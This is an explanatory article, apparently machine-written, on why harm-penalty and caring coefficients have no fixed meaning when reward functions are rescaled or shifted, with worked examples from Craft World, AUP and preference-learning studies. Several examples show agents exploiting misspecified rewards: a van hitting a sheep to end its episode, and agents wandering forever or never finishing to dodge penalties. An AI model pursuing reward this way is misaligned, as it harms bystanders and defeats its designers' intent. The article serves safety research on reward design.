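# Why a Fixed Harm Penalty Has No Fixed Meaning: Reward Scales and Caring Weights

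## What does it mean that a utility or reward function has no fixed units?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice under risk. Engineers who train artificial agents use something similar, a reward function, which gives the agent a number for every step it takes. The agent then looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In both cases the numbers have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten does not change the agent's choices.

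The missing unit matters when a designer wants an agent to do its job without hurting anyone. The designer may subtract a penalty for harm from the agent's reward, or add a weighted term for what happens to other people. Both methods need a coefficient, such as 5, and what that number means depends on how much information a utility or reward function holds.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

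The standard account comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In it, an agent chooses among lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, summing to one. A certain outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions on how a person ranks lotteries. Under completeness, the person either prefers one of any two lotteries or finds them equally good. Under transitivity, a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Under continuity, if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Under independence, replacing the same portion of two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which one the person prefers. For example,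 a person who prefers A to B also prefers a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C to a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C.

People do not always choose this way, and not everyone thinks they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the best-known challenge to independence, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that offers slightly more money with a 1% risk of nothing. If a 66% chance of $2,400 is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, many of them switch to the gamble, which independence forbids. Continuity is also disputed, because it rules out an outcome so bad that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of it. Many people say they would never risk death for $10, yet the same people cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Continuity matters for harm because an agent that refused every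 risk of a given harm, whatever the benefit, would have no ordinary utility function.

For rankings that do meet the four conditions, the theorem has two halves. The first is existence. There is a function u on outcomes such that the person finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility, where

EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x),

that is, the utility of each outcome x times its probability in L, summed over all outcomes. The other half is uniqueness. If u represents the ranking, then so does cu + b for any positive c and any b, and no other function does. The move from u to cu + b is a positive affine transformation, though philosophers often write "positive linear transformation" for the same thing. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out both halves for a finite set of outcomes in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer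 checks each step of a proof.

The construction used to prove existence shows why exactly two numbers stay free. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome x in between, u(x) is the probability at which the person is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. The person's preferences settle every utility except the 1 and the 0. Whoever writes down the function chooses those two for convenience, and could choose any other pair in which the best outcome gets the higher number.

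### What survives a change of units

The *Decision Theory* entry gives an example with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75, and if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Each utility on the second scale is four times the utility on the first, plus one.

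Now offer the traveller a lottery over all three cities, with a 20% chance of Amsterdam, 40% of Bangkok and 40% of Cardiff.

| | u | 4u + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |
| Expected utility of the lottery | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Gap from Amsterdam to Bangkok, divided by gap from Bangkok to Cardiff | 3 | 3 |
| Cardiff divided by Bangkok | 1.33 | 1.25 |

On either scale, the lottery scores slightly lower than Bangkok for certain, so the traveller turns it down. Because the probabilities in any lottery sum to one, the expected value of cu + b is c · EU + b, where EU is the expected value of u. Changing the scale therefore multiplies every lottery's score by the same positive c and adds the same b, which leaves their order unchanged.

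The lower rows of the table show which comparisons reflect the traveller's preferences and which depend on the choice of scale. Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as Cardiff is above Bangkok on every permitted scale, but Cardiff is worth a third more than Bangkok only on the left-hand one. Amsterdam's zero does not mean it is worthless, since another choice of b would make it 1 or −40. The gap between Bangkok and Cardiff has no fixed size either, as it is 0.25 on one scale and 1 on the other. Temperature works the same way. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as a day at 10, because in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50, but the rise from 10 to 20 is twice the rise from 20 to 25 on both thermometers.

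Changing the utilities can change the best choice even when the outcomes stay in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

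The choice reverses because the ratio of the gaps changes. In the original numbers, the step from getting wet to staying dry with an umbrella is as large as the step from there to staying dry without one. In the new numbers it is only half as large, and with a 60% chance of rain the umbrella is worth carrying only if that ratio exceeds two thirds. The second set of numbers therefore describes a walker who minds rain less. The ratio is also useful for catching errors. To illustrate uniqueness, Li rescales utilities of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village by multiplying by c = 4 and adding b = 1, and prints 5, 3.5 and 1. Rome should be 3.8. At 3.5 it would sit 62.5% of the way from the village to Paris instead of 70%, so the numbers would describe someone with different preferences.

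### From outcomes to sequences of rewards

An artificial agent usually faces a long chain of decisions, commonly modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Some MDPs have terminal states, which the agent can never leave and in which it receives no more reward.

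The record of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Because the world is partly random, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. This is a lottery with trajectories as prizes, and the return G plays the role that u did before. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over such lotteries fix G up to cG + b. But designers write down R, a function of single steps, so we also need to know which changes to R produce those changes to G. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves in Theorem 3.12 that these preferences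 determine R up to positive scaling, a restricted form of potential shaping, and arbitrary changes to the reward of unreachable transitions.

Scaling is the easy part: multiply every reward by c and every return grows by the factor c. Unreachable transitions are steps that can never occur from any starting state, so their rewards enter no return that matters. Potential shaping needs a definition. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number and gives terminal states zero. The shaped reward is

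R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On each step, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state equals the amount subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted on the first step.

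A robot goes from a start through a corridor to a terminal goal, earning rewards of 0 and then 10. With γ = 0.9, its return is 9. If the start is given a potential of 2 and the corridor a potential of 5, the rewards become 2.5 and 5. The return is then 2.5 + 0.9 · 5 = 7, which is lower than before by exactly the start's potential.

The restriction in the theorem follows from this. If Φ has the same value k in all starting states, shaping lowers every return by k, which is a shift with b = −k. If Φ differs between starting states, returns from different starting states shift by different amounts, and the ranking of lotteries can change. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the optimal policies remain the same even then, because the agent does not choose where it starts. Adding a constant to the reward of every step differs from adding one to every return when episodes end at different times,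 because the returns of longer episodes change by more.

In practice, no one has anything close to full information about an agent's preferences over all lotteries, and behaviour reveals less than those preferences would. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) starts from the observation that two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy, so no one can tell them apart by watching that policy, however long they watch.

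Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that simply maximises expected return, but it can change the behaviour of one that chooses with some randomness. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's expected return minus that of the best available action, and β sets how sharply the agent discriminates between actions. If two actions differ by one unit of return and β is 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time. If all the rewards are doubled, it does so about 88% of the time. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that positive scaling is not among the changes to the reward that preserve such a policy when β is fixed. This hardly gives reward a fixed unit, because doubling the rewards and halving β restores the original policy. The unit of reward is tied to β,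 which someone also had to choose.

### Two objectives with a second term

Designers add a second term to a reward function mostly because they cannot list everything that matters. For example, a robot may be rewarded for crossing a room, perhaps with a small penalty for each step. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the optimal policy goes straight through it, because the task reward doesn't depend on the vase. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) cites this example and one from Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent out for coffee kills the people who stand between it and the counter.

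One remedy is to charge the agent for the damage. Write R for the task reward and H for harm, a number that grows as the damage to others gets worse. The agent then maximises

R − λH,

where the penalty coefficient λ sets how heavily harm counts. Krakovna and colleagues studied penalties of this form in 2019. Their penalty measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, which may be the initial state or the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. A broken vase is a deviation under either baseline, and with a large enough λ the robot walks round.

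A measure of deviation also counts changes that everyone welcomes. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that the avoidance of side effects is only a stand-in for the avoidance of harm to other people, and that a side effect everybody likes needs no avoiding. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues take this as a reason to put the other people into the formula directly. In its simplest form, with a single bystander, their agent maximises

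α₁ · (own reward) + α₂ · (bystander's reward).

They call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent pursues only its own task when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and works only for the bystander when α₁ = 0. In between, breaking a vase the owner would miss lowers the robot's reward by α₂ times the owner's loss, while breaking one the owner hoped to get rid of carries no penalty and might even raise the reward. Their full versions allow for several bystanders, each with a separate coefficient, and for uncertainty about what those bystanders want. One version adds the others' reward while everyone acts at the same time. Another adds the return the others can expect from the state the agent leaves behind when it finishes.

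In both formulas, a designer can multiply the whole sum by any positive number without changing the optimal policy, because the sum is itself a reward function. Before they were combined, the task reward, the harm and the bystander's reward could each be rescaled just as freely, for example from units to thousands. Once they are terms of one sum, rescaling one of them and leaving the coefficients alone can change the optimal policy, because it changes that term's weight relative to the others.

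## Why does rescaling the task reward change how much harm the agent accepts?

Suppose an agent can do its job in two ways, a careful way and a way that earns more task reward but hurts somebody. Write ΔR for the extra task reward that the harmful way brings and ΔH for the extra harm, both as expected totals over the whole job. An agent that maximises R − λH takes the harmful way when ΔR − λΔH is above zero, which is the same as

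ΔR / ΔH > λ.

The penalty coefficient λ therefore sets how much task reward the agent must gain to accept one unit of harm. With λ = 2, the agent adds a unit of harm only if it gains more than 2 units of task reward, so it accepts up to 5 units of harm for a gain of 10.

Multiplying the task reward by 10, for instance by giving a delivery robot 10 points per parcel instead of 1, would not change the robot's behavior if there were no harm penalty. With the penalty at λ = 2, an option that used to gain 10 units of reward justified up to 5 units of harm. The same option now gains 100 units and justifies up to 50. The robot will therefore accept up to ten times as much harm for the same deliveries, although neither λ nor the injuries each option causes have changed.

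### The general result

For any positive number c,

cR − λH = c · (R − (λ/c)H).

The expression in brackets is the objective of an agent with the original task reward and a coefficient of λ/c. Because returns are sums of rewards, the equation also holds for the expected return of every policy, and multiplying by c does not change how the policies rank. So if a designer multiplies the task reward by c and leaves λ unchanged, the agent has the same optimal policies as one with the original task reward and a coefficient of λ/c. In the parcel example, the robot behaves as if its coefficient had dropped from 2 to 0.2.

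A lower coefficient can never reduce the expected harm. To see why, let policy 1 be optimal at λ₁ and policy 2 at a higher coefficient λ₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own coefficient, so

R₁ − λ₁H₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁H₂ and R₂ − λ₂H₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂H₁.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the task rewards gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so H₁ is at least as large as H₂. Multiplying the task reward by a number above 1 therefore raises expected harm or leaves it unchanged.

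How much the harm rises depends on the agent's options. Suppose a robot can choose its working pace freely, and a pace that causes x units of harm earns √x units of task reward, so speeding up brings diminishing returns. The robot maximises √x − λx, and the best choice is x = 1/(4λ²). At λ = 2 it causes 0.0625 units of harm. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 10, the robot behaves as if λ were ten times smaller, at 0.2, and causes 6.25 units of harm, a hundred times as much. In other settings, as the Craft World case below shows, the same change of scale may have no effect.

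If an agent maximises α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times a bystander's, only the ratio α₂/α₁ affects its behaviour, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. Weights of 1 and 0.05, for example, describe the same agent as weights of 20 and 1. If the designer multiplies the agent's own reward by c and keeps both weights, the effective ratio becomes α₂/(cα₁). Multiplying the bystander's reward by c instead makes the ratio cα₂/α₁.

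The same is true of any objective that is a weighted sum, whether or not the second term is harm. Such objectives are still common. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods for training agents on several objectives at once rely on a linear weighted sum, including some that their designers describe as constrained optimisation.

### The result in the AUP paper

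Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proved a version of the result for a particular penalty. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is based on the idea that damage tends to interfere with many different aims at once. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every aim that needs a clean floor. So besides the task reward R, they give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. They penalise any action that changes how well the agent could pursue these auxiliary rewards, compared with doing nothing at that step. They divide this penalty by a scaling term of its own to get P, and the agent maximises R − λP.

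Part (b) of their Proposition 1 concerns a designer who replaces R by cR + b, with c positive. It states that multiplying λ by c as well leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof takes one line:

cR + b − cλP = c(R − λP) + b.

The right-hand side is a positive affine transformation of the old objective, and Turner and colleagues rely on such transformations leaving the optimal policy unchanged. The step also requires P to stay fixed when R changes, and it does because P depends only on the auxiliary functions. The constant b doesn't affect the optimal policy as long as all episodes have the same length.

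A designer who rescales the task reward from R to cR + b has to make the correction described in the proposition. Without it, the objective becomes cR + b − λP, which equals c(R − (λ/c)P) + b, so the agent acts on a penalty coefficient of λ/c instead of λ.

Multiplying a reward function R by 10 makes it no more or less misspecified, yet the proposition requires λ to be ten times larger. This is hard to reconcile with Turner and colleagues' suggestion elsewhere in the paper that λ, loosely speaking, expresses how far the designer believes R might be misspecified. A designer's doubts about R can be a reason to raise or lower λ from its current value, but they cannot determine what λ should be until someone has fixed the scale of R.

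### A published test

In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed the effect with an agent that makes a single choice. It goes left, up or right, and each direction gives a separate reward for each of two objectives. Going left, for instance, gives 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards. It learned to go up with equal weights, right with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and left with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

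The researchers then multiplied all rewards for the first objective by 20 and kept the weights the same. The agent now went right under equal weights and also under weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which they had chosen to favour the second objective nine to one. The λ/c rule explains this result. A weight of 0.1 on a reward 20 times larger has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the original reward, so these weights favoured the first objective by more than two to one.

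Abdolmaleki and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom, trained to run fast while using little energy. When they made the energy penalty ten times larger, agents trained on weighted sums no longer earned a high task reward at any weight they tried. They conclude that knowing which objective is preferred isn't enough to narrow down the reasonable weights, because those also depend on the scale of each reward.

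Their two objectives compete, but neither is the welfare of another agent. An experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues provides the best numbers for a case with a bystander.

### The key and the box

The experiment takes place in Craft World, a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents enter at the top-left corner, and each has to make a box and then leave. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and access to a factory, which requires a key. The only key starts near the entrance, and an agent can put it down in only two places, near the entrance and near the exit in the bottom-right corner.

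The first agent, the acting agent, learns its policy. The second follows a fixed routine in which it collects whatever it still lacks, makes its box, puts the key down near the exit and leaves. If it has wood and a hammer but another agent has the key, it goes to the spot near the exit and waits. If the acting agent leaves with the key, the second agent can't finish and receives −100.

The acting agent maximises its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's, with α₁ fixed at 1. Since the environment is deterministic and later rewards count in full, each return is the sum of its rewards. The acting agent learned one of three policies, depending on α₂. The table gives the returns that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report for each policy, then each policy's weighted score at α₂ = 0.05, first with the original rewards and then with the acting agent's rewards multiplied by 10.

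| Acting agent's policy | Own return | Second agent's return | Score at α₂ = 0.05 | Score with own rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −30.15 | −246.15 |
| Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 | −26.65 | −251.65 |
| Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −34.25 | −331.25 |

The last two columns are arithmetic on the published returns. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't train an agent on the rescaled rewards.

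A switching value is a value of α₂ at which the best policy changes, and it lies where two policies have the same score. For leaving with the key and returning it,

−24 − 123α₂ = −25 − 33α₂, so 90α₂ = 1 and α₂ = 1/90.

Returning the key costs the acting agent one unit and saves the other agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough to make it worthwhile. For returning the key and letting the other agent go first,

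−25 − 33α₂ = −33 − 25α₂, so 8α₂ = 8 and α₂ = 1.

Waiting lowers the acting agent's reward by eight units and spares the other agent an eight-unit loss, so the acting agent waits only if it cares more about the other's reward than about its own. The switching values match those in the paper, whose authors also worked them out by hand. Leaving with the key and waiting score equally at a caring weight of 9/98, or about 0.09, but the agent doesn't change its policy there because returning the key scores higher than both.

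Multiplying the acting agent's rewards by 10 changes its returns to −240, −250 and −330. Returning the key then lowers its return by 10 and still saves the other agent 90, so the first switching value rises to 1/9. Waiting lowers its return by a further 80 and saves the other agent 8 more, so the second switching value rises to 10. Both values are ten times what they were, as the general result requires.

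At α₂ = 0.05, the acting agent returned the key under the original rewards. Under the new rewards, it leaves with the key, and the second agent's return falls from −33 to −123. The acting agent's caring weight has not changed, but it now leaves a bystander stranded in the grid to save one unit of its original reward, or about one step.

With α₂ = 0.5, however, the agent returns the key on either scale, because 0.5 lies above both 1/90 and 1/9 and below both 1 and 10. A designer who tested only that weight would see no difference after the rescaling and might conclude that the scale doesn't matter.

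### Why behaviour jumps

Scaling up the acting agent's own rewards in Craft World changes its behaviour abruptly, not gradually. Starting from α₂ = 0.05, the change comes at a multiplier of 4.5, where the effective weight, 0.05/4.5, equals the threshold of 1/90. The agent returns the key at a multiplier of 4.4 and leaves with it at 4.6.

Each policy has a fixed pair of returns, so its score plotted against α₂ is a straight line. The acting agent's own return sets the line's height at α₂ = 0, and the second agent's return sets its slope. At any α₂ the agent picks the policy with the highest line, so it switches policies only at values of α₂ where another line crosses the highest one. Multiplying the agent's own reward by c multiplies every switching value by c, so a weight that the designer hasn't changed can end up on the other side of one, where the agent chooses a different policy.

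Training agents with more weights does not necessarily produce more kinds of behaviour. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard grid task in which each step reduces the reward by 1 and treasures farther from the start are worth more. They trained agents at 101 evenly spaced weightings of treasure against time and found only eight of the ten best compromises. They expect a better choice of weights would find the other two, which means that only narrow ranges of weights lead to them.

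Not every agent changes its behavior in such sharp steps. At a switching value, the agent is indifferent between two policies and may mix them. An agent that chooses with some randomness changes its behavior gradually around that value, and one with a continuous range of options, like the robot choosing its pace, can adjust by small amounts. But if the agent has only a few distinct plans, a designer can rescale the reward several times with no effect and then see a large one.

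### Knowing both functions

To work out how much of its own reward an agent will give up to spare another agent harm, a designer needs to know both agents' reward functions as well as the coefficient. With the original rewards in Craft World, α₂ = 0.05 means that the agent gives up one unit of its own reward whenever that saves the other agent more than 20. After the rescaling, the same 0.05 means that the agent gives up what used to be one unit only if that saves the other agent more than 200. Returning the key saves the other agent 90, so the agent returns it before the rescaling but not after.

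Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a similar interpretation for another version of their method, where the second term is the probability that whoever comes next will still be able to do a particular task. They write that once α₁ is fixed, α₂ can be understood as a "budget", the amount of negative reward the agent will accept to keep that task possible.

In their example, the acting agent collects a package from a locked mail room and must then leave the key in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can reach the nearest place, four can reach the next, and all five can reach the farthest. Each step costs the acting agent 1. It leaves the key in the nearest place when α₂ = 1, in the next when α₂ = 5, and in the farthest when α₂ = 25.

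The budget is measured in the acting agent's own reward, so a budget of 25 covers 25 steps only if each step reduces that reward by 1. If each step reduced it by 5, the same budget would cover five steps. By the λ/c rule, the agent with α₂ = 25 would then behave as the agent with α₂ = 5 did before, leaving the key where one of the five cannot get it. The agent with α₂ = 5 would leave it where three of the five cannot.

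Knowing both functions also helps only until one of them changes, and designers often revise reward functions. Turner and colleagues treat reward specification as a repeated process in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct the function. If a correction only multiplies the reward by c, Proposition 1(b) gives the new λ.

Most corrections change some rewards and leave others alone, so multiplying λ by a single c can't preserve all the old trade-offs. Suppose a designer doubles the delivery robot's reward for each parcel but not its bonus for arriving on time. λ would have to double where the robot might do harm to deliver another parcel, but stay the same where it might do harm to be on time. A single λ can't meet both requirements, so the designer has to decide again how much harm each kind of success is worth.

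Sometimes the designer does not know the functions, because a program has estimated them from people's judgements. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study what a program can learn from such judgements. A person compares two trajectories and may answer that neither is better overall, for example because one car journey is faster and the other safer. From many such answers, the program learns a separate reward for each objective.

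Under Drago and colleagues' model of how people answer, knowing exactly how often people give each answer is not enough to recover the rewards for two objectives. It determines the sum of the two rewards, but it determines their difference only up to an unknown positive factor c, and it does not show which reward belongs to which objective. Scaling the difference by c changes both rewards, unlike multiplying one reward by c, but it has a similar effect on the weights. Drago and colleagues prove that applying weights to the learned rewards is equivalent to applying different weights to the true ones, and that those different weights are c times as far from an even split.

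Suppose the designer has labelled the two rewards correctly and c is 0.5. A weighting of 90% for safety and 10% for speed is 40 percentage points from an even split. The program halves that distance, so it trains the policy that suits 70% for safety and 30% for speed. The designer could not discover this by collecting more comparisons of the same kind, because every value of c fits them equally well.

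## When does adding a constant to the reward change how the agent treats others?

Adding a constant b to a utility function over final outcomes doesn't change the agent's choices, but a designer usually adds the constant to the reward for each step. If the agent can influence how many steps it takes, it can also influence how many times it receives the constant.

### Where the constant cancels

If the agent makes a single choice, every option gains b and the options keep their order. If every episode lasts exactly T steps and later rewards count in full, every policy gains bT. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1, every policy gains

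b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

If a task never ends and γ = 0.9, adding b = 2 to the reward at every step raises the discounted return by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, whatever the agent does. When the increase doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the agent accepts the same harm at the same λ as before.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal typically fail this condition, because some paths to the goal take more steps than others.

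Write ΔR and ΔH again for the extra task reward and extra harm of a harmful way of doing the job, and ΔT for the extra steps it takes, which is negative if the harmful way is quicker. Without discounting, the agent takes the harmful way when

ΔR + bΔT > λΔH.

So b has no effect on this choice only if both ways take equally long.

### A shortcut and a detour

A robot can reach its goal by a 4-step shortcut that does 3 units of harm, by a 10-step detour that does none, or by wandering harmlessly for a while before finishing. Each step brings a reward of −1, λ is 1, and there is no discounting. The table gives R − λH for the three plans, first with the original rewards and then with a constant added to every step.

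| Plan | Original rewards | 0.6 added per step | 1.2 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, 4 steps, harm 3 | −7 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| Detour, 10 steps, no harm | −10 | −4 | 2 |
| Wandering, 100 steps, no harm | −100 | −40 | 20 |

With the original rewards, the robot takes the shortcut because the detour's six extra steps would reduce its reward by 6, which outweighs the 3 units of harm avoided at λ = 1. After the designer adds 0.6 to each step's reward, the six extra steps reduce the total by 2.4, so the robot takes the detour. The robot's choice changes at b = 0.5.

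Every reward in this task is −1, so adding 0.6 has the same effect on the choice between the two routes as multiplying by 0.4. Either change lowers the switching value of λ from 2 to 0.8. But if the added constant b exceeds 1, every step earns a positive reward, so the robot earns more the longer it wanders and does best by never finishing. No positive multiplier could produce this, because it would leave every reward negative.

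A designer who wants the robot to hurry might instead subtract a constant from the reward at every step. At λ = 3 with the original rewards, the detour scores −10 and the shortcut −13, so the robot takes the detour. Subtracting 1 from every step changes the scores to −20 for the detour and −17 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut and someone gets hurt.

A positive constant doesn't always make the agent gentler, either. Suppose a gardening robot can finish in 4 steps, or work for 10 steps in total and earn a bonus of 5 for a second job that does 3 units of harm. With a reward of −1 per step and λ = 1, finishing early scores −4 and carrying on scores −8, so the robot finishes early. If we add 0.8 to each step's reward, finishing early scores −0.8 and carrying on scores 0, so the robot carries on. The constant favours the longer plan, whether that plan does more harm or less.

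### The potential at the end of the episode

Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, in which each step's reward changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If every state has the same potential k, the change is −(1 − γ)k on every step. This equals b when

k = −b/(1 − γ).

Over an episode of T steps, the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the last one. The first term shrinks to zero in an endless task with γ below 1, but remains in an episode that ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this remaining term can change the optimal policy, because it depends on where the episode ends. The paper cites Grześ's 2017 remedy of giving every terminal state a potential of zero. A constant potential breaks that rule unless the constant is zero.

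The rule is stricter than necessary. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), it is enough that the leftover term does not depend on the agent's actions. With a constant potential, the term is γᵀk, which depends only on the length of the episode. It therefore doesn't affect the agent's behavior when all episodes are equally long, but it can when the agent decides when to stop. Grześ's correction works in that case too, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes, because it allows episodes to end at different times.

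For a constant shift, the correction amounts to a final reward for ending the episode. The agent still gains b on each ordinary step, but on the last step, where the new state has potential zero, it gains −k = b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.6, that is 6 instead of 0.6. This final reward equals the discounted total the agent would have collected from the constant by continuing forever, so the agent no longer loses anything by finishing.

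Without discounting, the payment would be infinite, so the designer needs another method, such as a fixed episode length. Suppose every episode lasts 20 steps and the robot keeps collecting the constant while it stands idle after reaching its goal. Adding 0.6 per step then raises both routes by 12, and the shortcut beats the detour 5 to 2. This restores the designer's original trade-off, including the 3 units of harm. A designer who wants the robot to take the detour should raise λ above 2, which makes the intention explicit and doesn't reward delay.

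Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based. The "+ b" in Proposition 1(b) of Turner and colleagues needs similar care. The appendix sums the constant to b/(1 − γ), which assumes the task never ends, but episodes in the experiments end at the goal or after 20 steps. Reaching the goal earns 1 in all but one of their environments. At their discount factor of 0.996, a constant of 0.1 per step would be worth about 1.9 over 20 steps. An agent six steps from the goal would earn about 1.6 by going straight there, including the goal reward, so it would earn more by staying away until the episode timed out.

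### Constants in learned rewards

A designer may unknowingly add a constant to the reward when a program learns that reward from people's judgements. Usually, people compare two short stretches of behaviour of equal length, and the program assumes that they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises both totals equally, so the comparisons cannot determine the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows that this ambiguity leaves the optimal policy undetermined in tasks of variable length, and reports catastrophically poor results in grid worlds where nobody corrected for it.

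One of the paper's tasks makes the danger to a bystander easy to see. A delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. An ordinary move on a plain road costs 1. Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination and one move from a sheep. Driving on brings 50 − 9 = 41, and hitting the sheep brings −50. If the learned reward happens to be 11 lower on every move, driving on brings −69 and hitting the sheep −61. The van now hits the sheep to get the episode over with, although the comparisons that trained it would fit the original reward just as well. (The figures for the shifted reward are arithmetic on the paper's rewards, not an experiment.)

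Comparing a step with no step at all can determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever at a reward of 0. An ordinary step then has a positive reward only if it is better than a step after the episode has ended. Skalse and colleagues reach a compatible result for people who compare stretches of any length, including an empty one. If these people choose with Boltzmann noise of a known β, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including the constant. Few data sets include comparisons between a step and nothing, and many researchers avoid the problem by giving all episodes the same length.

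### An agent that counts others only when it stops

The caring objective of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues has a version in which an agent's power to decide when it finishes matters especially. The acting agent does its task alone, and others begin only after it has reached a terminal state. On each ordinary step it receives α₁ times its own reward. On the step that ends its task it also receives

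γ · α₂ · (the return others can expect from the state it leaves behind).

If others can expect a negative return, for instance because they receive a reward of -1 on each step, this final reward is a penalty. The agent can delay it, or escape it by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that this incentive is probably undesirable, and their Proposition 1 gives conditions that remove it. If there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative on every step, and at least one policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from wherever it starts, then every optimal policy finishes with probability 1.

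The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy had some chance of going on forever from some state. It would then receive a negative reward on infinitely many steps, so its expected return from that state would be minus infinity. The policy that always finishes does better because its return is finite, whatever the penalty at the end. α₁ must also be above zero. At α₁ = 0 the steps add nothing to the agent's return, so going on forever scores 0, which is better than any ending that leaves others with a negative return.

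Adding a positive constant can mean that the condition on the agent's own reward no longer holds. Suppose an agent earns −1 per step, can finish in 25 steps, and leaves others with an expected return of −30. With both weights at 1, finishing scores −55 and going on forever scores minus infinity. If we add 1 to each of the agent's own rewards, finishing scores −30 and going on forever scores 0, so the agent never leaves. The people waiting for it never get to begin, but the objective includes no loss for them because it includes their welfare only once the agent has stopped. Raising the caring weight makes this worse. At α₂ = 10, finishing scores −300, while going on forever still scores 0.

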